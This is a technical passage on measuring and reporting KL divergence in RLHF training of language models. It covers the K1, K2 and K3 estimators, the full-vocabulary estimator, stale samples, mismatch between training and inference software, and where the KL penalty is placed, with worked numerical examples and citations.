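The total in the numerator also depends on the tokenizer, because several token sequences can spell the same text. Suppose a reference model always writes "yes", half the time as a single token and half the time as "y" followed by "es", and the trained policy always uses the single token. The KL divergence between token sequences is log 2, or 0.693 nats, but the divergence between the visible texts is zero because users see the same word every time. The text divergence is never larger than the token-sequence divergence, but calculating it requires adding up the probabilities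 of every token sequence that spells each text.

The case is harder when the policy and its reference have different tokenizers, for instance when the reference comes from another model family. The chain rule in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* requires both models to share a tokenization and a rule for ending a response, and Amini and colleagues likewise define the divergence for two models with a common alphabet. With two tokenizers, the next-token distributions cover different sets of tokens, so there is no position-by-position divergence to add up. The models still have a divergence over texts, but calculating it requires the same computationally heavy sum over token spellings.

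### Why researchers plot the square root

Bai and colleagues found that reward rose roughly linearly with √KL(π ‖ ρ), where ρ is the starting policy. They explain this by considering a small change of size d in the policy, for which KL is roughly proportional to d². The starting policy had not been optimized for reward, so there is no reason to expect it to be at a maximum or minimum of reward, and the change in reward is roughly linear in d. Reward gain is therefore roughly proportional to √KL, so doubling the gain requires about four times as many nats.

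In the two-response case, with a reward of 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the reward gain is exactly d, the shift away from 0.5, and KL is about 2d². The predicted gain is therefore √(KL/2):

| Policy's probability of "yes" | Reverse KL (nats) | Actual reward gain | √(KL/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.0201 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| 0.90 | 0.368 | 0.40 | 0.429 |
| 0.99 | 0.637 | 0.49 | 0.564 |

The prediction is nearly exact for the small change and 15 percent too high for the largest.

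Bai and colleagues tested policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They split their human preference data in half, trained a set of reward models on each half, then trained the policies against one set and checked them with the other. The relation held approximately for much of training. When policies of different sizes shared a reward model, their lines were roughly parallel. If that holds generally, a developer could train a small policy and use its slope to predict the reward of a larger one.

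They put several limits on the claim. The smaller policies were less stable, so some runs ended early. In one comparison, the scores from the two halves of the data agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the training reward model gave the higher score. The rewards are also model scores, which in a later experiment predicted a larger improvement than human raters found. Bai and colleagues describe the possible uses as conjecture.

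Their argument also depends on where training starts. If a policy has already reached a maximum of the reward, the linear term vanishes and small changes in reward are proportional to KL itself. A second round of training on the same reward might therefore not produce a straight line. The slopes also come from responses limited to 32 tokens. Since KL per response usually grows with length, they would be a poor guide for a model that writes thousands of tokens.

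One of the paper's "bolder guesses" is that the straight line might be an upper limit on reward for a given KL. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved a version of this. If rewards under the reference policy are sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are about as rare as in a bell curve or rarer, no policy can gain more than √(2σ² · KL), where σ² describes the spread of those rewards. In the two-response case σ² is 1/4, so the last column of the table equals this limit. For some rewards with more frequent extreme values, the limit has an extra term proportional to KL, so the gain may rise above the square-root line.

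Reward can rise in a straight line with √KL even when the policy has moved far from its reference. This is a reason to doubt Bai and colleagues' inference, from their straight lines, that most of training stays in the region of small changes. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the best policy for a given β gains exactly β times the sum of the forward and reverse KL. In the two-response case, this gives 0.455 × (0.368 + 0.511) = 0.40, which matches the actual gain. When rewards follow a bell curve with the same spread under both policies, the forward and reverse KL are equal, and the gain is proportional to √KL for changes of any size.

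### Averaging and plotting square roots

Taking the square root before averaging gives a different result from taking it after. Suppose a policy diverges by 1 nat on one prompt and 25 nats on another. The average of the square roots is (1 + 5)/2 = 3. The average divergence is 13 nats, and its square root is 3.61. A reader who squares the 3 to recover the average divergence gets 9 nats instead of 13. The average of the roots is smaller than the root of the average unless all the divergences are equal. The same issue arises when an author averages over random seeds or training runs.

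Averaging the KL before taking the square root is the safer convention, because squaring the result gives back the average KL. It also avoids taking the root of a single sampled response's log-ratio, which has no real square root when it is negative. An author who averages roots instead should also report the average KL.

A plot can show the square root of KL in two ways. A square-root axis keeps its labels in nats and changes only their spacing, so "25" sits five times as far from zero as "1". An axis of square-rooted values labels the same two points "5" and "1". The curves look identical, but a reader who mistakes the second kind of axis for the first will read 25 nats as 5. Bai and colleagues plot square-rooted values, and Gao and colleagues also use √KL as the variable in their reward curves. Axis titles such as "√KL, with KL in nats per response" or "KL in nats per response, square-root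 scale" prevent the mistake.

The choice between nats and bits still matters after taking the square root. A divergence of 25 nats is 36.1 bits, and the square roots are 5 and 6.01. Values of √KL computed in bits are therefore about 1.2 times those computed in nats, a gap small enough that readers could mistake it for a real difference between two policies.

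## Estimating the divergence from samples

Even with the chain rule, nobody can compute the exact per-sequence KL of a real language model. The divergence between two next-token distributions is easy to calculate exactly, but the chain rule requires that calculation for every possible beginning of a response, and the number of beginnings grows exponentially with length. Amini and colleagues point out that the set of responses is infinite without a length limit, and that exact calculation is hard even for some much simpler models.

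Laboratories estimate the divergence by averaging a formula over sampled responses. The formula is unbiased if its average over many samples equals the true divergence. Its standard deviation measures how far the value from a single sample typically falls from that average.

### K1, K2 and K3

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three formulas that training software now uses widely. All three start from the probability of the sampled item under the reference, divided by its probability under the policy:

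r = ρ / π

K1 = −log r

K2 = ½ (log r)²

K3 = (r − 1) − log r

K1 is the log-ratio from the definition of KL, so it is unbiased. It is negative whenever the reference gives the sample a higher probability than the policy does. An average over a few samples can therefore be negative, even though the true divergence never is.

K2 is never negative, but it is biased. Schulman shows that its average matches the true KL to second order when the two distributions are close, so the bias is then very small.

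K3 adds r − 1 to K1. The expected value of r under the policy is Σ π · (ρ/π) = Σ ρ = 1, so the added term has mean zero and K3 stays unbiased. K3 is never negative, because log r is at most r − 1 for any positive r. The added term can also reduce noise, since it is high when K1 is low.

The proof that r averages 1 assumes that the policy can produce everything the reference can. Suppose a policy always answers "yes" and the reference does so half the time. The true reverse KL is log 2, or 0.693 nats, which K1 gives for every sample. K3 gives −0.5 + 0.693 = 0.193 instead, and because every sample gives the same value, nothing in the results would reveal the error. Top-k or top-p truncation of the policy can cause the same error.

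The simplest way to estimate forward KL is to draw samples from the reference and swap the two models in each formula, as *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) does. Schulman also gives a formula, r log r − (r − 1), that estimates forward KL from the policy's samples. For a policy of (0.9, 0.1) and a reference of (0.5, 0.5), this formula has a standard deviation of 1.18 nats, compared with 0.30 for K3 with samples from the reference.

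### When K3 is less noisy than K1

In the earlier two-response case, with a reference of (0.5, 0.5) and a policy of (0.9, 0.1), r for "yes" is 0.5/0.9 = 0.556, so K1 is 0.588 and K3 is 0.588 − 0.444 = 0.143. For "no", r is 5, so K1 is −1.609 and K3 is 4 − 1.609 = 2.391. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, K1 and K3 both average 0.368. The table gives the same calculation for three policies, with standard deviations for a single sample.

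| Policy | True KL (nats) | K1, standard deviation | K2, average | K2, standard deviation | K3, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.55, 0.45) | 0.0050 | 0.100 | 0.0050 | 0.0005 | 0.0007 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.368 | 0.66 | 0.285 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | 0.637 | 0.46 | 0.307 | 0.74 | 4.47 |

In the top row, K1's standard deviation is about 150 times K3's. To bring the standard deviation of the average down to 10 percent of the true value, K1 would need about 40,000 samples and K3 would need two. In the middle row, both need more than 300. K2 has the smallest standard deviation there, but its average is 23 percent too low, and more samples would not correct that.

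K3 is by far the worst of the three in the bottom row. About 71 percent of its average comes from the response "no", which the policy gives 1 percent of the time. A sample of 50 responses has a 61 percent chance of not containing "no". In that case, K3 gives 0.188 nats, less than a third of the true value, with no visible spread. K1 gives 0.683 nats on the same sample, 7 percent too high.

Schulman found the same dependence on closeness with pairs of normal distributions. At a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for K1 and 1.42 times for K3. At a true KL of 0.5, it was 2 times for K1 and 1.7 times for K3, and K2 was biased upward by 25 percent. K2's bias can thus go in either direction, so a reader cannot correct a published K2 figure without more information.

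### The full-vocabulary estimator

K1, K2 and K3 use only the probabilities of the token that the policy happened to pick. The full-vocabulary estimator uses the rest of the next-token distribution as well:

1. Draw a response from the policy.
2. At each position, run both models on the text so far and compute Σ π(v | hₜ) · log( π(v | hₜ) / ρ(v | hₜ) ) over every token v in the vocabulary, including the end-of-response token.
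3. Add the results over all positions, then average over responses.

The chain rule makes the estimate unbiased, and the estimate cannot be negative because every next-token divergence is zero or greater. Its only remaining randomness comes from the text before each position.

The extra computing time is small. Amini and colleagues show that it grows no faster than the time needed to generate the responses, because a model must already calculate the whole distribution to pick each token. Memory can be a problem, since with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the probabilities for a 1,000-token response take up about 200 megabytes per model in 32-bit numbers, compared with 4 kilobytes for the sampled tokens alone. A program that only measures the divergence can discard each distribution after computing the sum, but training software may have to keep them.

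Zhang and Ba propose a version that takes less compute. It computes the sum exactly over the k most probable tokens, draws one more token from the remainder, and adds that token's log-ratio multiplied by the remainder's total probability. The estimate is unbiased for any k. Leaving out the remainder makes the estimate biased but less noisy, which worked better below a certain sample size in their simulation of gradient estimates.

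The full-vocabulary estimator can have a larger variance than K1, although Amini and colleagues also published a proof that it never does. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found a counterexample in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*. A policy writes "ax" or "bx", each half the time. The reference gives each of these a probability of 1/4 and gives "bz" 1/2. Both of the policy's responses have a log-ratio of log 2, so K1 always gives the correct divergence. The full-vocabulary estimator gives 0.144 for "ax" and 1.242 for "bx", which differ widely but average to the correct value.

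Such cases seem to be uncommon in practice. Re and colleagues tested eight combinations of model pair and response length, and the full-vocabulary estimator had lower overall variance than K1 in all of them. It had higher variance on only 1.5 percent of individual prompts, although the share was 12.3 percent for one model pair, Tülu-3.

Averaging over the vocabulary reduced the variance most for models that were close together. The variance was 86 percent of K1's for a GPT-2 pair, 32 percent for a Gemma-2 model and its starting point, and 6 to 11 percent for successive versions of the Gemma-2 model. For small changes, the variance of K1 is about twice the KL, so its standard deviation is about √(2 · KL) and shrinks more slowly than the KL. This averaging removes the part of the noise that comes from the choice of token at each position.

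### The film-review experiment

The widest published comparison of these estimators on one model pair is by Amini and colleagues. The pair was a GPT-2 model trained on film reviews and a policy they had fine-tuned from it to write positive reviews, using a direct alignment algorithm and preferences from a sentiment classifier. They used the first two to eight tokens of 512 held-out reviews as prompts and sampled 4,000 responses to each. Re and colleagues later repeated the experiment with a policy they trained the same way.

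| Estimator | Average, Amini and colleagues | Standard deviation | Average, Re and colleagues | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 6.76 | 0.16 | 6.69 | 3.32 |
| K3 formula on whole responses | 6.28 | 2.54 | 6.47 | 35.67 |
| Full-vocabulary | 6.76 | 0.11 | 6.69 | 2.05 |

In the two columns of standard deviations, Amini and colleagues give the spread of an average over all 512 prompts, with one response to each, while Re and colleagues give the spread for a single response. Dividing the single-response figure of 3.32 by the square root of 512 gives 0.15, close to the 0.16 that Amini and colleagues report.

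Amini and colleagues tried two more estimators, which also gave 6.76 with the same spread as K1. One was the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which weights each distinct response according to its chance of entering the sample. The other was Schulman's form, with the added term r − 1 multiplied by a coefficient fitted to reduce noise. With ten responses per prompt, the spread fell to 0.05 for K1 and 0.03 for the full-vocabulary estimator, but was still 0.79 for the K3 formula.

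They attribute the low average of 6.28 to numerical instability in computing r − 1, and the large spread to rare responses with enormous values of r. These were often negative reviews, which the reference model readily generates but the fine-tuned policy almost never does. The effect was strongest for neutral and negative prompts.

The average may also be low partly because the sample missed rare responses, as happens with the (0.99, 0.01) policy. Re and colleagues also found a shortfall of 0.22 nats. With about two million responses, a spread of 35.67 should leave an error of only about 0.025 nats, but a sample that misses the most extreme responses underestimates the spread as well as the average, so the actual error may be much larger.

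### K3 on whole responses and K3 summed over tokens

The poor results above come from the K3 formula with r as the ratio for a whole response. Software for GRPO usually applies K3 to each token instead. By the chain rule, the sum of K3 over a response's tokens is also an unbiased estimate of per-sequence KL, but it behaves very differently from K3 applied to the whole response.

Suppose every token in a 50-token response is 1.2 times as probable under the reference as under the policy. The ratio for the whole response is then 1.2^50, or about 9,100.

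| Formula | Calculation | Value (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| K1, either way | −50 × log 1.2 | −9.1 |
| K3 on the whole response | 9,100 − 1 − 9.1 | 9,090 |
| K3 summed over tokens | 50 × (0.2 − 0.182) | 0.88 |

The result of Amini and colleagues is therefore not evidence against K3 summed over tokens. The summed estimator has a milder form of the same weakness, since a single token with a probability of 0.01 under the policy and 0.5 under the reference still contributes 45 nats. K1 has the same value whether it is summed over tokens or computed on the whole sequence, because logarithms add.

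K2 is unsuitable for whole responses because it can greatly overestimate the divergence. If log-ratios are normally distributed with a mean of 10 nats and a variance of 20, K2 averages ½ × (10² + 20) = 60, but the true divergence is 10.

The statement "we used K3" does not by itself identify which of these versions an author used. A formula that works well for reporting may be unsuitable as a training penalty, because it can have the right average but the wrong gradient.

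### Rounding errors when the models are nearly equal

Early in training, the two models can be so similar that rounding matters. *On Numerical Issues of Divergences Between Nearly Equal Distributions* (Amos, 2026) traces how this happens in each estimator. All of them subtract one log-probability from another, and rounding the two separately can erase a small difference. BF16, a common 16-bit number format, stores values between 1 and 2 in steps of 1/128. A log-probability between −1 and −2 can therefore be wrong by 0.004, nearly as much as the divergence of the (0.55, 0.45) policy.

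K3 can also be inaccurate in 32-bit arithmetic when the log-ratio is small. For a log-ratio of 0.0001, K3 is about 5 billionths, but rounding r to a 32-bit number can introduce an error of up to 60 billionths. Amos recommends calculating K3 for small log-ratios from a series whose first terms are d²/2 + d³/6, where d = log r.

In the full-vocabulary sum, positive and negative terms nearly cancel. For the (0.55, 0.45) policy they are 0.0524 and −0.0474, each about ten times the size of their sum. Replacing each term with π(v) times the K3 formula for that token leaves the total unchanged and makes every term positive. Amos tested the arithmetic but not its effect on training. Some of the corrections that improve accuracy for small differences also overflow when the models are far apart. Converting both models' outputs to 32-bit numbers before calculating log-probabilities is usually enough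 for a final policy several nats from its reference.

### Stale samples

All of these estimators of reverse KL assume the responses come from the policy being measured, but training systems often reuse responses from a slightly older one. Suppose the reference is (0.5, 0.5), the older policy was (0.7, 0.3) and the current one is (0.9, 0.1). The true reverse KL of the current policy is 0.368 nats. Averaged over the older policy's responses, K1 gives 0.7 × 0.588 − 0.3 × 1.609 = −0.071, while K3 gives 0.818.

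The negative K1 figure at least shows that something is wrong, but K3 stays positive and looks plausible. PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate* function returns K3 for each token, and its developers warn in the manual page that the result estimates neither direction of KL on tokens from any other source.

The full-vocabulary estimator still gives 0.368 here, because a one-token response has no earlier tokens that could have come from the older policy. In longer responses, text sampled from the older policy affects the prefixes at which the estimator computes the divergence. In the earlier two-token example, the second position diverges more after "no", and the older policy samples "no" more often than the current policy does, so the estimate is 0.532 nats instead of 0.436.

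A standard correction multiplies each response's value by a weight, which is the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older one. In the one-token example, the weights are 1.286 for "yes" and 0.333 for "no", and they bring both averages back to 0.368. Amini and colleagues give this correction for K1 and for the full-vocabulary estimator. Shah and colleagues warn of high variance for long responses, because the weight is a product over the response's tokens.

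The effective sample size measures how much information remains after weighting. As a fraction of the actual sample size, it is one divided by the average squared weight. In the example, this fraction is 84 percent. If a response contained 20 independent choices of this kind, the fraction would be about 3 percent, so 1,000 responses would be about as informative as 30 fresh ones.

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, saw importance weights fail in training. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on responses from its initial version, weighting each token separately. By step 11 the effective sample size had fallen below half the actual sample size, and from then on the model drifted away from the results of training on fresh responses. The mean log-ratio per token between the two versions was then only −0.15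 nats. For a divergence estimate reported in a paper, generating new responses from the final checkpoint is simpler and safer than reweighting old ones.

### When two programs disagree about the same model

Even fresh responses may come from a slightly different distribution than an author thinks, because the program that generates text, such as vLLM, and the training program can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B, in which vLLM continued a sentence with "that" while the training program's most probable token was a colon followed by line breaks.

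The causes are common in fast numerical software. The programs use different code for the same operation, and adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding. The number of responses processed together can also change that order.

In measurements from 2025 and 2026, the size of the disagreement depended heavily on the set-up. Li and colleagues found less than 0.001 nats per token when the generating program used BF16, and about 0.02 when it used FP8, an 8-bit format that reduces the compute needed for generation. Over long responses, the FP8 difference added up to 8.9 nats. In the *Diagnosing* experiments with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the gap in log-probability was small on average in each batch but close to 1 for a few tokens.

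Mixture-of-experts models are more vulnerable to rounding differences because they send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, and a tiny difference can change which ones. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared such a model with a conventional one. The differences in the conventional model's outputs stayed small and were consistent with BF16 rounding, while the mixture-of-experts model had a long tail of large differences. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) reports a case in which the training and inference probabilities differed by more than a factor of two for 10 percent of tokens.

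The worst mistake in reporting a KL is to take the policy's log-probabilities from the program that generates the samples and the reference's from the training program. Differences between the programs then look like movement of the policy. If the programs differ by 0.02 nats per token, a policy identical to its reference could appear to be 4 nats away from it over 200 tokens.

Scoring both models with the same program and settings removes most of this error. A smaller error remains because the text still comes from a slightly different distribution. It disappears as the policy approaches the reference, since all the log-ratios then approach zero. Weighting the tokens to correct for it can do more harm than good in a mixture-of-experts model. Yu and colleagues calculated that a few extreme weights made the error bound for a corrected training update more than 20 times the bound for an uncorrected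 one.

The disagreement may not be visible in an ordinary KL log. In one of the *Diagnosing* runs, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, while K1 and K3 between successive policies stayed close to their values in a run with no mismatch. Positive and negative K1 values for individual tokens cancel in a batch average. The average absolute difference between the programs' log-probabilities and the largest difference are a better check.

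### Choosing an estimator and a sample size

The following steps suit an author who wants the reverse KL of a finished model.

1. **Generate fresh responses** from the final checkpoint and score them with both models in the same program. Convert the models' outputs to 32-bit numbers first.

2. **Use the full-vocabulary estimator if the whole distributions are available**, and calculate K1 on the same responses as a check. Both are unbiased, so a gap much larger than their sampling error points to a mistake, such as stale text or a missing end-of-response token.

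3. **If only the sampled tokens' log-probabilities are available, use K1** for a per-sequence figure. K3 summed over tokens is a good alternative when the policy has barely moved and neither model's distribution is truncated. K2 and the K3 formula on whole responses are unsuitable for a published figure.

4. **Run a pilot to find the standard deviation.** The required number of responses is the square of that standard deviation divided by the acceptable error. With the single-response figures of Re and colleagues and an acceptable standard error of 0.2 nats, K1 needs (3.32/0.2)², or about 276 responses. The full-vocabulary estimator needs 106, and the K3 formula on whole responses about 31,800. Before a pilot, √(2 · KL) is a rough guide for K1. At 6.69 nats it predicts 3.66, not far from the measured 3.32.

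5. **Spend the sample on prompts before responses** if the figure is meant to describe a wider population of prompts. Suppose the true divergence varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 3 nats, and responses to one prompt vary by 2.05. With 500 prompts and one response each, the standard error is √((3² + 2.05²)/500) = 0.16 nats. With 50 prompts and ten responses each, it is √(3²/50 + 2.05²/500) = 0.43. For a fixed benchmark that includes every prompt of interest, the variation between prompts drops out, and each prompt needs enough responses of its own.

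6. **Look at the largest contributions.** If removing the top 1 percent of responses changes the average by much more than its standard error, the sample may be too small to represent the rare responses, and the calculated standard error is probably too low as well. Drawing a second sample of twice the size is a direct test.

7. **Print the estimator with the result**, including whether it was applied to tokens or whole responses, the number of prompts and responses, the standard error, and the software and number format used for generating and for scoring.

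## Reporting the training penalty separately from the distance travelled

Papers on RL often describe their KL penalty by naming an estimator and a coefficient, for example "K3 with β = 0.001". These are training settings, not measurements of how far the model moved from the reference. They also don't fully specify the penalty, because the estimator can go in two places in the training objective, and moving it from one to the other can make the penalty push the model away from the reference instead of toward it.

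### In the reward or in the loss

Training software changes a model's parameters in small steps. It follows the gradient, which gives how fast and in which direction an objective changes with the parameters.

When the penalty is in the reward, the software calculates the estimator's value for a response, multiplies it by β and subtracts the result from the reward. The RL algorithm then treats that value as a fixed number. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) gives PPO with K1 as the standard example. When the penalty is in the loss, the software adds β times the estimator's formula to the loss and differentiates the formula. GRPO usually does this with K3.

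Tang and Munos and Shah and colleagues show that an estimator with the right average can still give the wrong gradient. The average of an estimator K is the sum of π(y | x) · K(y) over all responses, and both factors depend on the parameters. The product rule therefore gives two terms:

∇E(K) = E( K · ∇log π(y | x) ) + E( ∇K )

The first term comes from changes in how often the policy gives each response, and the second from changes in K for a fixed response. A penalty in the reward supplies only the first term, and a penalty in the loss supplies only the second.

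K1 is log π − log ρ, so its gradient for a fixed response is ∇log π, which does not depend on the reference policy ρ. This gradient averages to zero over responses sampled from π, because the probabilities add up to one whatever the parameters are. Putting K1 in the loss therefore has no average effect, whereas putting it in the reward gives the correct gradient.

For K3, the gradient for a fixed response is (1 − r) · ∇log π, where r = ρ/π. The ∇log π term again averages to zero, and the −r · ∇log π term averages to the gradient of KL(ρ ‖ π). K3's value therefore estimates the reverse KL, but using K3 in the loss reduces the forward KL.

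K2 is a biased estimator of the KL divergence, but its gradient is K1 · ∇log π, the same gradient that K1 gives when it is used in the reward.

The table uses the two-response case again, with policy probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, reference probabilities of 0.5 each, a reward of 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and β = 0.455. The gradients are with respect to the probability of "yes", so a positive value pulls that probability back toward 0.5. The last two columns show where training ends.

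| Penalty | Average gradient at 0.9 | Final probability of "yes" | Final reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward, or K2 in the loss | 2.197 | 0.90 | 0.368 |
| K3 in the loss | 4.444 | 0.82 | 0.225 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | approaches 1 | approaches 0.693 |
| K3 in the reward | −2.247 | approaches 1 | approaches 0.693 |

K3 in the reward has the wrong sign here. It is 2.391 for "no" and only 0.143 for "yes", so subtracting it from the reward discourages "no", which the policy already gives too rarely. A paper that reported only "K3, β = 0.455" could be describing a policy at 0.225 nats or one close to 0.693.

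### Later tokens and older policies

Each token a language model chooses affects the divergence at later positions. In the earlier two-token example, the second position diverges by 0.02 nats after "yes" and 0.5 after "no". The gradient of the per-sequence KL with respect to the first token's probability of "yes" is therefore 2.197 + 0.02 − 0.5 = 1.717. K2 in the loss, applied to each token separately, gives 2.197 because it leaves out the first token's effect on the second position. K1 in the reward gives 1.717 if the algorithm credits each token with the log-ratios of the tokens after it.

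Liu and colleagues avoid this gap by treating the whole response as a single action, so their proof that K2 in the loss matches K1 in the reward does not cover the token-by-token version. For K3 in the loss, the token-by-token gradient is a sum of forward KL gradients along text sampled from the trained policy. Tang and Munos point out that this is not the gradient of any divergence between whole responses.

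The two gradients also weight individual tokens very differently. Suppose a token is 100 times as probable under the policy as under the reference. K1 in the reward multiplies ∇log π by log 100, or 4.6, while K3 in the loss multiplies it by only 0.99. If the token is instead 100 times as probable under the reference, the multipliers are −4.6 and −99. K3 in the loss therefore does little to restrain tokens that the policy overuses, and a few tokens that it underuses can dominate an update.

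When the responses come from an older policy, the penalty needs the same kind of importance weight as a measured divergence. *DeepSeek-V3.2* multiplies K3 by such a weight at each token. When the software differentiates this product, it gets both terms of the product rule. In the two-response case, their sum is the correct gradient, −2.247 + 4.444 = 2.197, even if the older and current policies are still identical. In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) study which importance weights each KL direction and estimator needs.

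### What happened in training

Shah and colleagues tested K1 and K3 in both places. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Each update used fresh responses from the current policy.

| Penalty | Gradient of the per-sequence KL | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | unbiased | stable |
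| K1 in the loss | zero on average | often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | biased | partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | biased | stable |

With K1 in the loss, the Llama model was unstable at every β except 0.1. The Qwen model was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1. The paper's text and figure caption differ on 0.1. In theory, these runs should have matched training without a penalty. Shah and colleagues suggest that the extra term, though zero on average, added enough noise to disrupt them.

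They then compared the two stable versions on other tests. For the Qwen model at β = 0.05, K1 in the reward achieved relative gains over K3 in the loss of 6.21 percent on mathematics and 19.06 percent on college physics, chemistry and biology. For the Llama model, the relative gains were 15.94 percent on mathematics and 3.65 percent on the sciences. In a shorter Qwen experiment, putting K3 in both the reward and the loss, which supplies both terms of the gradient, also beat K3 in the loss alone.

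These comparisons match β but not the distance from the reference. Lower values of β gave higher accuracy with both versions, and the forward KL from the starting model stayed lower with K3 in the loss. Some of the advantage of K1 in the reward may therefore come from a penalty weaker in practice. Shah and colleagues say their measurements of divergence and entropy do not explain the gap.

Tang and Munos compared the methods at equal distance instead. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH and plotted its training reward against its per-sequence reverse KL. At β = 0.001, K3 in the loss and a correct K1 gradient produced similar curves. K1 in the loss produced the most divergence for a given reward, whatever the value of β. Tang and Munos suspect that the first two methods agreed because the policy stayed close to its reference, where forward and reverse KL are nearly equal.

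Both papers can be right, because two methods can follow the same reward–KL curve and still stop at different points on it. A comparison at equal β would then favor one of them. The measurements also differed, since Tang and Munos plotted reward on the training task and Shah and colleagues tested final models on other questions.

The methods did give different results when the models were far apart. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, with KL divergence as the only objective. Putting K3 in the loss reduced the reverse KL only slightly. Applying the K1 gradient to each token separately did reduce it, and including each token's effect on later tokens reduced it faster.

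Other papers reject K3 in the loss more firmly. *Towards Transparent RAG* (2025), on training models to cite evidence from retrieved documents, reports that switching from K3 to K2 improved stability and performance. Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, found that K3 stagnated on Sudoku puzzles, K1 collapsed, and K2 trained steadily to the highest reward. Their models refine a whole response over several steps instead of writing it token by token, so the researchers had to apply each formula to the whole response. The ratio in K3 can then become enormous, as in the earlier 50-token example. Their result therefore does not contradict the stable runs of Shah and colleagues, who applied K3 to single tokens.

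### Reward scaling and the strength of β

β is a price in units of reward per nat, so rescaling the reward changes what it means. GRPO treats the responses to a prompt as a group, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. A KL penalty in the loss does not go through that division.

If the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.25, dividing by it multiplies every difference in reward by four. Maximizing 4 · E(r) − β · KL gives the same policy as maximizing E(r) − (β/4) · KL, so a β of 0.04 with the scaled rewards has the same effect as a β of 0.01 with the original rewards.

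The factor also varies between prompts. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers. It is 0.5 when half the answers are correct, 0.25 at about 93 percent, and 0.1 at 99 percent. The same β therefore weakens as p approaches 1. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* shows that, with these rewards, dividing by the standard deviation makes training maximize 2 · arcsin(√p) instead of p.

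If rewards are not divided by their standard deviation, their scale affects how strong the penalty is. For example, scoring wrong answers −1 instead of 0, while correct answers still score 1, doubles the gap between the two rewards and halves the relative strength of β. GRPO as described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* subtracts the average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation.

Putting the KL penalty in the reward before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation causes a different problem. Suppose a group consists of two correct responses with log-ratios of 2 and 4 nats, and β is 0.01. Their rewards after the penalty are 0.98 and 0.96, with a standard deviation of 0.01, so GRPO normalizes them to +1 and −1. The result is the same with β at 0.1, so β no longer controls the strength of the penalty in such a group.

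*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* reports that this combination collapsed for models with 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters. K1 in the reward was stable for Shah and colleagues, whose RL method compares each reward with the average of the others but doesn't divide by a standard deviation. This difference in normalization is a likely reason for the opposite results. To remedy the collapse, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* normalizes the task rewards first, then subtracts from each token's score β times the sum of the log-ratios from that token onward.

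The controller that Ziegler and colleagues used to reach a target KL updated β after each batch, as Lambert describes:

new β = β · (1 + c · e)

Here e is the measured KL's relative excess over the target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2, and c sets the speed of adjustment. If the target is 6 nats, the measured KL is 9 and c is 0.1, e reaches its limit of 0.2 and β rises by 2 percent. Reporting only the initial β from such a run gives readers little information about the penalty at the end. A single run can also use several values of β at once. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that different subjects benefit from different penalties, and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none.

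Resetting the reference model also changes the effective penalty. Ackermann and colleagues show that, if every stage reaches its exact optimum, k stages with resets end at the same policy as one stage with β/k. Four stages at β = 0.1 would then correspond to one at 0.025. In their experiments, the two approaches reached similar reward model scores, but resets gave a significantly higher true reward, so even a corrected β did not determine the outcome.

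### Settings in training libraries

Software libraries use different names for these choices. Shah and colleagues list the settings that put K1 in the reward in three of them:

| Library | Settings |
|---|---|
| verl | `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` and `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"` |
| OpenRLHF | `kl_estimator="k1"`, with `use_kl_loss` left off |
| SkyRL | `trainer.algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` and `trainer.algorithm.kl_estimator_type="k1"` |

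The "kl" setting in verl and the "k1" setting in the other two libraries select the same formula. In OpenRLHF, a second option moves the estimator into the loss, so an author should report both settings and the library's version.

TRL's GRPO trainer uses K3 for the penalty in its loss and by default divides rewards by each group's standard deviation. In its 2026 documentation, Hugging Face gives a default β of 0, which turns the penalty off, and cites several studies that found the penalty unnecessary. On another page, an example of training in the style of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, based on a public recipe, sets β to 0.001. "We used GRPO in TRL" could therefore describe a run with or without a penalty.

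The default also affects the training log, because TRL records its "kl" metric only when β is not zero. Metric names can also mislead. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* reports a quantity called "PPO-KL" and describes it as drift from the reference policy. PPO itself limits movement from the policy that generated the latest batch, so a reader could easily mistake "PPO-KL" for the smaller divergence from that policy.

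### Training without a KL term

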